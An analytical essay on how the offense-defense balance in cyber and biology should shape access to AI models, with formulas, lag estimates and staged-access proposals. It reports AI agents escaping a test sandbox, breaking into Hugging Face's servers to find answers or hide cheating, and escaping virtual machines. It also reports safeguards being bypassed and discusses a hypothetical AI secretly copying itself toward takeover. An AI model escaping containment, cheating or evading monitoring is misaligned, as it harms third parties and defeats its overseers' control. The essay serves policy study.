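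The other state may therefore see the interceptors as preparation for a first strike, even if their owner wants them only for protection. Such worries helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses in a 1972 treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

Kallenborn describes a similar problem with undersea sensors. Some scholars regard nuclear weapons as the ultimate defensive weapon, because they let a state retaliate after any attack. On that view, sensors that could find every nuclear submarine would favor offense, even though they cannot damage anything by themselves. Defensive weapons can also protect an invading army from the people it is invading.

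AI that protects computer networks could have the same effect between states. Huntley and Shives note that a state's confidence in its military networks influences its decisions about physical attacks. States can also hide offensive cyber tools, so a rival cannot easily check whether a new programme is purely defensive. A technology can therefore be defense-dominant for the state that owns it and still make war more likely, although this does not make it dangerous to give a hospital a better way to find security flaws.

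### Whether the balance changes much

One skeptic argues that the balance rarely changes much, even when technology does. The main evidence is the rate of death in war from 1400 to 2013, which varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to aircraft in that time. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks.

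The skeptic's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. If a new technology makes attack easier, each side gains as an attacker but loses as a defender, so the balance of power may stay about the same.

Critics reply that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance because the number depends on how often states fight and how many losses they will accept. The First World War was famous for its strong defenses, yet it is one of the peaks in the data. The graph also uses a logarithmic scale, and the rate on it moves between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a hundredfold swing that is enormous for the people who live through it even if the rate later returns to its average.

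Another weakness of the data on cyberattacks is that people adjust to the risk. Businesses put valuable things online partly because encryption protects them. If encryption had remained easy to break, the result might have been a much smaller internet rather than a larger share of money stolen. In the Second World War, teams of experts could break the German Enigma code. Today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly. This is a very large shift towards defense in one narrow area, although attackers can still trick people into giving up their passwords.

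The genome data are weaker still. They cover sequencing, which reads DNA, but an attacker would have to make DNA, and small groups have been able to afford sequencing for only a few years. The explanation that attackers are also defenders does not fit someone who has little to protect or does not expect to survive. The 600 years of records also have a selection bias, because nobody could have compiled them in a civilisation that had collapsed.

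The historical record is still a reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will favor one side everywhere. But a decision about access depends on how a particular tool changes what a particular attacker can do, which an average over all wars cannot show.

### Judgements that are narrow enough to use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update from October 2025, gave an argument for each side: attackers may need only one flaw, but every step of an attack risks detection. For biology, the 2026 report cites a single study suggesting that attack currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or gives novices new abilities. The answer affects which restrictions would work, because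 withholding basic laboratory advice would do little to stop an expert.

The assessment also finds that the balance in cybersecurity depends partly on who gets access to AI. This makes the allocation rule somewhat circular, since it uses the balance to decide who should get access. For example, critical industries adopt AI tools slowly because they have no standard way to check their quality, while attackers do not need such checks. A general release might favor attackers now but favor defenders once those industries had a reliable way to check the tools. Developers therefore need to estimate the balance that each access policy would produce, as well as the balance today.

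Any estimate also needs a date. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Later that year, two models did so in AISI's Zero Energy range. Individual attack tools can become useless even faster. Huntley and Shives point out that a tool may work only once, because the victim then fixes the flaw it exploits, or never, because an update removes the flaw first.

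The classifications that hold up best name a tool, an attacker and a date. Some examples for 2026 are:

- Air filtration in a school favors defense against a lone attacker with an airborne virus. This is the safest of these judgements.
- A model that finds software flaws probably favors the maker of a frequently updated browser over criminals with a similar model, but favors those criminals over the operator of an old water plant that is still connected to the internet.
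- A toxin design model may favor a skilled group with a laboratory over the hospitals that would have to treat its victims. The evidence is weaker here, because many designs fail and few researchers can legally test the dangerous ones.

The claim that "biology is offense-dominant" is too broad for this list. It can still be a reason to examine a new biological tool closely before releasing it, but not a reason to restrict air filters. For a general-purpose model with several of these uses, counting how many favor defense would not be enough, because some uses are more likely or more harmful than others.

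## When a domain's balance shifts

The offense-defense balance can change within months, even for well-maintained software. Mozilla publishes some security fixes in Firefox's public code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* that an AI model turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has open weights, so attackers can do the same without anyone's permission. Mozilla could shift the balance back by shipping fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

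### What moves the balance

Attacks can get cheaper even if nobody invents new kinds of attack. In AISI's Zero Energy range, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. Tasks that earlier models could already do get cheaper too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

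People also learn to get more out of a model they already have. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes Mozilla's sudden progress partly to more capable models and partly to better techniques for steering them and filtering their results. Attackers can improve their techniques too, so an open-weight model may become more dangerous after its release even if its weights stay the same.

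A new countermeasure shifts the balance towards defense. If most people had received an effective vaccine against a whole family of viruses, an attacker would gain much less from advice about that family, and an AI developer could relax its filters on the subject. Installing existing fixes more widely has a similar effect. For example, if a government paid water utilities to replace their oldest controllers, a tool that finds flaws in those controllers would endanger fewer plants.

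A company can keep a capability from attackers by withholding it as long as no one else has it. Once anyone can download a similar model, the restriction mainly affects defenders who would rather use the company's product.

### Why other developers catch up

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why a capability rarely stays with the developer that reaches it first. They describe a model's performance p as

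p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing for training. The function f_h gives the number of operations this money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time. The computing that a dollar buys on AI hardware has doubled about every two years, and for a decade researchers halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months, a 160-fold fall in four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

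Falling costs have two effects. The access effect lets developers with less money reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the leader, reach a higher level with the same money. A capability therefore appears first at the companies that spend the most, then at smaller companies and eventually among individuals, but by then the leaders usually have something better. They lose this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did years ago for reading handwritten digits.

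A leading developer's advantage can protect other people if someone uses it for defense. A stronger model can find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and a company with more computing power can run many more copies of that model. But Pilz and colleagues warn that leading developers may not build defenses unless governments pay for them, and that some defenses need legal permission, for example to access private networks.

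In biology, even a much better model may not be enough for defense, and sometimes defenders may not have a lead at all. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. A small laboratory could therefore be the first to build a specialised model with a dangerous capability.

Falling costs alone also don't explain how quickly followers have caught up. At the rate above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need almost two years, but the best open-weight models have recently caught up in months. Their developers probably spend more than a tenth of the leader's budget, or benefit from the leaders' work. One way to benefit is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which Ee and Kraprayoon consider very hard to stop.

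### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, bases a policy on the same pattern in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to Hendrycks and his co-authors. She accepts that terrorists could use advanced AI for attacks that kill very large numbers of people, but she objects to the aim of keeping such AI from them indefinitely.

She distinguishes between the most advanced models at any given time, which always take enormous computing clusters to train, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a known virus. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Knight First Amendment Institute's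 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls were very costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can use this time to prepare. Many of the preparations she suggests do not involve AI. They include plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on DNA orders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for this kind of work to complement restrictions on AI systems.

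Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, which Toner supports for limited periods. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thought it was already clear by 2025 that models would be able to help novices make known pathogens. If she was right, that buffer began well over a year ago.

Toner herself raises the most serious objection, that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too difficult. Critical infrastructure might prove extremely hard to secure, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She would still rather make the most of the time available than try to prevent access permanently.

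Ee and Kraprayoon support buffers but list their drawbacks. The public waits longer for the benefits of a new model, outsiders cannot check what its developer says about it, and organisations without access fall behind those that have it.

Restrictions can also hinder the defenders they are meant to help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Verified access for investigators would solve this problem, but only for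 organisations that arrange it before they are attacked.

### How long the lead lasts

*Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, collects several estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at about three months. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months for models released since January, or eight points on its index of general capability, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

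AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity comes from tests of two Chinese models. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulated attack. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

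GLM-5.3 came out in August and was close to Mythos Preview on at least one skill. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months before they wrote. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. According to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12 percent of Anthropic's trials, against 14 percent for Mythos. The article also reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems.

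The gap is wider in other tests. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different test. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So an open model may nearly match a closed one at writing exploits and still be much worse at carrying out a whole attack.

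Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, give the latest of these estimates, also for GLM-5.3. It may differ from the four-month figure partly because the counts stop at different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October to the spring, when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting from that model's announcement in April to GLM-5.3's release in August gives four to five months.

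The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap may be almost twice as large on tests with private questions as on public benchmarks. However, testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the original. If the same correction applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months, which is also the figure Ee and Kraprayoon use.

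None of these numbers measures biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities. The lag in biology probably depends on the kind of tool. Many advanced protein design tools are already open, so the lag there is small, but open general-purpose models may take some time to match the laboratory advice that closed ones give novices.

### What a four-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they get a new model L months before attackers do, and fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h months. When attackers get a similar model, the share of systems still exposed is

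2^(−L/h)

| Time to fix half of the remaining systems (h) | Still exposed after a 4-month lead | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 50% |

The same lead can be useful in one setting and nearly useless in another, as two invented rates show. If defenders with a four-month lead halve the share of exposed systems every two months, a quarter are still exposed when the lead ends. If halving it takes a year, 79 percent are still exposed, and getting down to 10 percent would take a lead of about 40 months, far longer than any current estimate of the lag.

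Only the ratio of L to h matters, so doubling the speed of repair has the same effect as doubling the lead. A developer can influence the lead by restricting its own model, but it cannot stop others from catching up. The speed of repair depends on software makers, the organisations that use their products, and governments willing to pay for the work. In a slow sector such as water supply, funding engineers may therefore help more than restricting the model for longer.

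The formula assumes that repairs start at once and eventually reach every system. If developers need two months to write the first fixes, the fast group has only two of the four months to install them, and half of its systems remain exposed at the end instead of a quarter. If repairs start at once but a fifth of systems can never receive a fix, the fast group still has 40 percent exposed after four months.

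The lead is also shorter for defenders who get access later. Anthropic's first partners received Mythos Preview in April, but power and water companies joined only by June, which gave them less than three months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

In late October 2026, a wave of critical flaws became public, including some in the software development platform GitLab. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described this as the moment when AI's cybersecurity risks began to materialise. Lambert also saw security teams' heavy workload as a sign that the system was working, and expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. A wave of disclosures does not show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because it can come from defenders finding more flaws as well as from attackers using them. Figures on how many systems had installed the fixes would be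 more informative.

### Widening access in stages

A developer could use such figures to decide when to widen access. Z.ai took a step in this direction with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. That left very little time for repairs. Even if defenders fixed half of the remaining exposed systems every two months, 84 percent would still be exposed after two weeks. The safeguards did not make up for the short delay, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

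A longer plan would tie each stage to a measurement. For example, only the makers and maintainers of widely used software would at first be able to use a hosted model that finds software flaws at full strength. The thresholds below are invented.

| Measurement | Condition for the next stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious reported flaws that have a patch | At least 80% | With a long queue, more discoveries mostly add to the wait |
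| Share of systems that install a patch within 30 days | At least 80% in each important sector | A national average could hide slow hospitals and utilities |
| Score of the best open-weight model on the same test | At least 90% of the restricted model's score | Attackers can already get most of the capability |

Meeting the first two conditions would show that defenders can keep up, so the developer could give access to more security teams and then to the public. The third would be enough on its own, because if attackers can already download most of the capability, waiting for slow organisations to catch up protects nobody and leaves other defenders with weaker tools. The developer would still need to restrict uses where its own model remained clearly better than the downloadable ones, such as carrying out an entire attack on a network.

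With a lag of four to seven months, an annual review would probably come too late. The developer could review access every three months, and immediately after events such as the release of a strong open model or a surprising test result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to the Zero Energy results, Help Net Security reports. Because the developer has a commercial interest, an outside body should take the measurements if possible.

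A model that gives virology advice would need different measurements, such as the success rate of novices in a laboratory trial, the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders, and the time from identifying a new pathogen to delivering the first million vaccine doses. The last two would probably change slowly, but a new model could change the first suddenly. An open competitor would also be a weaker reason to widen access in virology, because even a small further improvement in the advice might help someone complete an attack that kills many people.

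### Tightening access again

When the balance moves towards attack, access has to shrink. A company that hosts its model can add a filter, move some users to a lower tier or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also watch for misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These measures can't take back an exploit that a user has already saved, but they stop the user from asking for another.

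AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses these options. The developer can stop offering downloads or publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. A staged plan for an open-weight model therefore has to finish its stages before publication, while the developer still controls access.

After publication, governments can still restrict other things an attacker needs. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment, in addition to screening DNA orders. They also suggest that companies renting out large amounts of computing power check their customers and shut down models that are causing harm. This would make a large cyberattack campaign harder to run, but it would not affect a model small enough to run on the attacker's own computer.

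## When a domain was misjudged

Developers have to set access before they know for certain whether a model helps attackers or defenders more, so some will misjudge it. They may open access to a capability that turns out to help attackers more, or restrict one that would have helped defenders more.

Wrongly opening a hosted model is easier to correct than wrongly publishing a model's weights, because the developer cannot get the published copies back. The danger from published weights may still fade. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as software makers fix them. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, stay dangerous until there is a good defense against that pathogen.

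Wrongly restricting a model leaves people without protection they could have had, and hardly anyone notices. If criminals use a published model to attack a hospital, investigators may trace the attack to that model, but nobody can easily tell when a withheld model would have prevented an attack. Developers therefore probably have more reason to fear blame for opening a model than for restricting it.

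A restriction is easy to lift in principle, but those who still have access may benefit from keeping it in place. A company can charge more for something its competitors lack, and a government can gain an advantage over other countries. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that any body strong enough to stop the development of superintelligent AI would become a "lever" that many people would try to seize for their own ends. He fears it might go on to ban genetic enhancement of human intelligence, which he favors. Controls on nuclear weapons are intrusive too, but he thinks they stayed narrow because it was easy to draw a clear line around those weapons, which he finds very hard to do for AI.

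### How sure a developer should be

A simple formula can weigh the two mistakes against each other. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the domain is offense-dominant.
- H is the harm from opening access if it is.
- C is the cost of restricting access if the domain is in fact defense-dominant.
- k is the share of H that restriction would avert.

| Decision | Loss if the domain is offense-dominant | Loss if it is defense-dominant |
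|---|---|---|
| Open access | H | 0 |
| Restrict access | (1 − k) · H | C |

The expected loss from opening access is p · H. The expected loss from restricting it is p · (1 − k) · H + (1 − p) · C. Restricting has the smaller expected loss if

p · k · H > (1 − p) · C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + k · H)

Suppose H is 100 and C is 5, in any unit of harm. If restriction averts all the harm, the threshold is 4.8 percent, so a developer should restrict access even when it is 95 percent sure that defense has the advantage. If restriction averts only a tenth of it, because others release similar models, the threshold rises to 33 percent.

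| Share of harm averted (k) | Threshold if C = 1 | Threshold if C = 5 | Threshold if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

People who agree about a domain's offense-defense balance can still disagree about access. In an invented example, two advisers both see a 20 percent chance that a domain is offense-dominant. One thinks that C is 5 and that restriction would avert half the harm, so she wants to restrict access. The other thinks that C is 20 and that restriction would avert a tenth of the harm, so he wants to open access.

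Nobody has measured k. The blogger Scott Alexander guesses in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 percent, because its staff and computing power would move to competitors. He has in mind a company that stops work altogether, so his guess is weak evidence about one that withholds a finished model. He would prefer companies to commit to slowing down if their competitors do too. If C is 5, an agreement that raised k from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the threshold from 33 to 9 percent.

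The value of k also depends on how people use the delay. Buterin thinks a year of work with wartime urgency can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

A small k doesn't always favor opening access. If k is small because similar models are available elsewhere, defenders can use those models too, so C should also fall. If C and k both fall to a tenth of their earlier values, the threshold is 4.8 percent again. The 33 percent figure therefore applies only if the alternatives help attackers but not defenders. This could happen if a hospital's rules forbid its staff from using the models that criminals download.

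### What the formula leaves out

Restriction also deprives defenders of a useful tool in an offense-dominant domain, a loss the formula omits. If the loss is C in either kind of domain, a developer should restrict only if p is greater than C / (k · H). With H at 100 and C at 5, the threshold is 5 percent when k is 1 and 50 percent when k is 0.1, so the correction matters mainly when others release similar models.

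It also treats each decision separately, although mistakes can be correlated. Suppose a developer opens ten capabilities, each with a 4 percent chance of being offense-dominant. If the mistakes are unrelated, there is a 34 percent chance of at least one, and when any occur there is usually only one. If all ten judgements instead depend on the same assumption, such as that organisations install patches promptly, there is a 4 percent chance that all ten are wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but ten at once could overwhelm the people who respond to attacks and do far more than ten times the damage of one.

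A single developer can also make a dangerous capability public even if the others withhold their models. Suppose five developers each have a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 41 percent.

The average harm H can include a small chance of an enormous loss that past records don't show. Suppose a wrong release does 10 units of harm in 99 cases out of 100 and 9,010 units in the remaining case, for an average of 100. An analyst with records of 20 such releases has an 82 percent chance of seeing only the small losses, and would then estimate H at 10 and set the threshold at 33 percent instead of 4.8 percent, even if restriction averts all the harm. A loss that a society cannot recover from is worse still, because nobody can learn from it and do better next time.

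Finally, the formula leaves out abuse of power. Let q be the chance that a holder abuses a restricted capability, and A the resulting harm. If this can happen in either kind of domain, but only when access is restricted, the threshold becomes

p > (C + q · A) / (C + k · H)

When H and A are 100, C is 5 and q is 5 percent, the threshold is 9.5 percent if k is 1 and 67 percent if k is 0.1. If q · A is greater than k · H, restriction is never worthwhile, even when the domain is certain to favor attack.

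People's estimates of q seem to depend partly on where they have lived. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, traced his own trust in authority to growing up in Australia. Buterin, who comes from Russia, said the authorities there let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with facial recognition and visit them days or months later. He suggested that people who would accept their own government taking over the world should imagine a randomly chosen major government doing it instead.

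### When the holder is the source of the danger

Buterin argues in *d/acc* that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples come from Covid. Governments funded research that gives viruses new abilities, and this research may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. Coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates led to a political backlash.

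The research is the closest parallel to restricted AI, because if Covid came from it, trusted holders released the thing they were studying. But the origin of Covid is still disputed. The other two examples show a different danger, that many people have to bear the consequences of a central body's mistake.

Buterin also thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their militaries from safety rules. If he is right, a restriction that covers everyone else could leave the largest risk in place.

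The main reply is that more holders create more chances for failure. Suppose each holder has an independent 2 percent chance per year of a serious accident or leak. The chance of at least one such failure is 18 percent a year with ten holders and 64 percent with fifty. Buterin also accepts that wide access may not keep power balanced. If everyone's AI improves at the same exponential rate, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same, but if better AI improves faster, even a small lead keeps growing.

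In 2026, incidents involving AI developers' own agents tested both arguments. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a research model available only inside the company was mainly responsible. OpenAI calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models. Alexander notes in *The Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI seems to have learned only days later that its own agents were responsible.

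Accounts differ on the agents' goal. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that they were looking for the test's answers. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, reports that they were trying to hide earlier cheating.

The design of the test probably contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among the causes and also discusses how far safeguards covered internal tests. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Cheating therefore could not lower the score of an agent that was unable to solve a task.

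The damage appears to have been limited. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Hugging Face found no effect on anything it offers to the public. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September and restarted on October 1 without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Agents that OpenAI used to test the new environment still found ways to escape the virtual machines meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it has fixed those weaknesses.

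Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Engadget mentions reports about Google, and Financiarul reports more than 100 such incidents across leading laboratories. That figure is secondhand and does not show how serious most of the incidents were.

These incidents support Buterin's argument, because keeping the model inside OpenAI did not protect Hugging Face from it. They also support the reply, because failures at several companies suggest that each new developer of such models adds a chance of an accident. In the formula, k is less than 1 even if nobody else has a similar model, because the holder can cause some of the harm itself.

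The incidents are weaker evidence about abuse of power, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack. They also do not show that publishing the model would have been safer, since many users would probably have monitored their agents even less than OpenAI did.

An open model helped Hugging Face investigate the attack after closed models had blocked its requests. But in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the open model did not stop the attack, and that Hugging Face had not applied to the trusted access programmes beforehand.

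### Whether one domain can make up for another

A mistake in one domain matters less if strong defenses elsewhere can contain it. The computer scientist Wei Dai expects AI to speed up research in every field, and argues that if even one field favors attack, that could be enough to destabilise the world or cause human extinction. Asked about this objection, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that domains that favor defense can compensate for those that favor attack. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but he doubts that physical warfare as a whole clearly favors attack more than it did 1,000 years ago.

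Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, are more pessimistic. They imagine a hostile AI that could take over the world, opposed by defensive AI that follows its owners' intentions. Their "single domain theorem" is that the whole defense fails if attack wins in any one domain where winning is enough for takeover. This is true almost by definition, but it is uncertain whether any single domain is enough. They think an extremely deadly bioweapon plausibly could be.

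They still recommend a "Swiss cheese" defense, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's holes. As with the independent defenses in Lohn's model, this works only if an attack must pass through every layer.

Whether stronger defense in one domain can compensate for weaker defense in another depends on the same condition. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of success in biology and a 5 percent chance in cybersecurity, and defenders then cut the chance in cybersecurity to 1 percent.

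| What the attacker needs | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both domains | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Success in either domain | 52.5% | 50.5% |

Better cybersecurity helps a great deal against an attacker who must hack a DNA supplier to get past its screening, but hardly at all against one who can make the pathogen without breaking into a computer. Likewise, Buterin's own example is that fixing cybersecurity would rule out the AI takeover scenarios that depend on hacking.

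A defense in one domain can also reduce the damage from a successful attack in another. Buterin says most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from supply chains breaking down. Local power and food production could therefore save many lives even if nothing stopped the missiles.

Otto and SammyDMartin point out that defensive AI also has to obey the law, while hostile AI does not. A private security system may have few legal options outside its clients' servers, and a police system can act only in its own country and only after someone breaks the law. Defenders may also have advantages, such as money, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. The two writers rate biology as strongly offense-dominant and cybersecurity as moderately so, but call the ratings speculative and the overall balance uncertain.

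In their worked example, a hypothetical AI passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself onto other systems. Independent monitors notice unusual network traffic, and people shut the AI down. The real case in July went less well. Monitoring works as a second layer of defense only if it is switched on, and Mowshowitz's post quotes Harry Booth as saying that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

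A developer of a general-purpose model should therefore not assume that a strong defense in one domain offsets a danger in another unless attackers would have to get past the defenses in both.

### Limiting the damage from either mistake

A developer that restricts a model can reduce defenders' losses by sharing the model's outputs, such as software fixes. If the outputs give defenders 80 percent of the model's benefit, C falls from 5 to 1. The threshold then falls from 4.8 to 1 percent when k is 1, and from 33 to 9 percent when k is 0.1, which makes restriction easier to justify. But the developer still decides whose software to examine, and attackers can learn from the fixes.

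If there are several independent holders, defenders refused by one can ask another. But more holders also means more copies that someone could steal or misuse. Holders that train their models in similar ways may also make similar mistakes, so they may be less independent than they look.

An alternative is to divide control of a single copy of the model among several organisations. One could host the model, another could decide who is eligible to use it, and a third could check the logs. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of going along with an abuse, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. This arrangement does little to protect against accidents at the organisation hosting the model.

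Outside audits can find problems that a company misses or leaves out. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own investigation of the July attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning. Both reports came out more than six weeks after the attack, so auditors would need continuous access to stop an attack in progress. They should also check how many legitimate applicants a developer turns away, so that they look for access that is too strict as well as too loose.

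Expiry dates make it harder for a mistaken restriction to become permanent. OpenAI plans to keep its training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it did not explain what those safeguards would look like. A restriction on users with a similarly open-ended condition could last indefinitely. With an expiry date, whoever maintains the restriction would have to produce new evidence to renew it.

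Buterin would accept an emergency cut in computing power if liability proved too weak. To make such a cut possible, he proposes that permission to run industrial AI hardware expire each week unless three major international bodies, including at least one with no military ties, sign a new approval. If any one of them refused, all of the hardware would stop.

Whether a restriction or a permission should expire by default depends on whether wrongly restricting the model would be worse than wrongly releasing it. The restriction on a model that finds flaws in browsers could lapse unless someone renews it, but for a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the permission should lapse instead. Even when the browser model's restriction lapses, the public should get access only to a hosted version, which the developer can still withdraw, and not to the weights.
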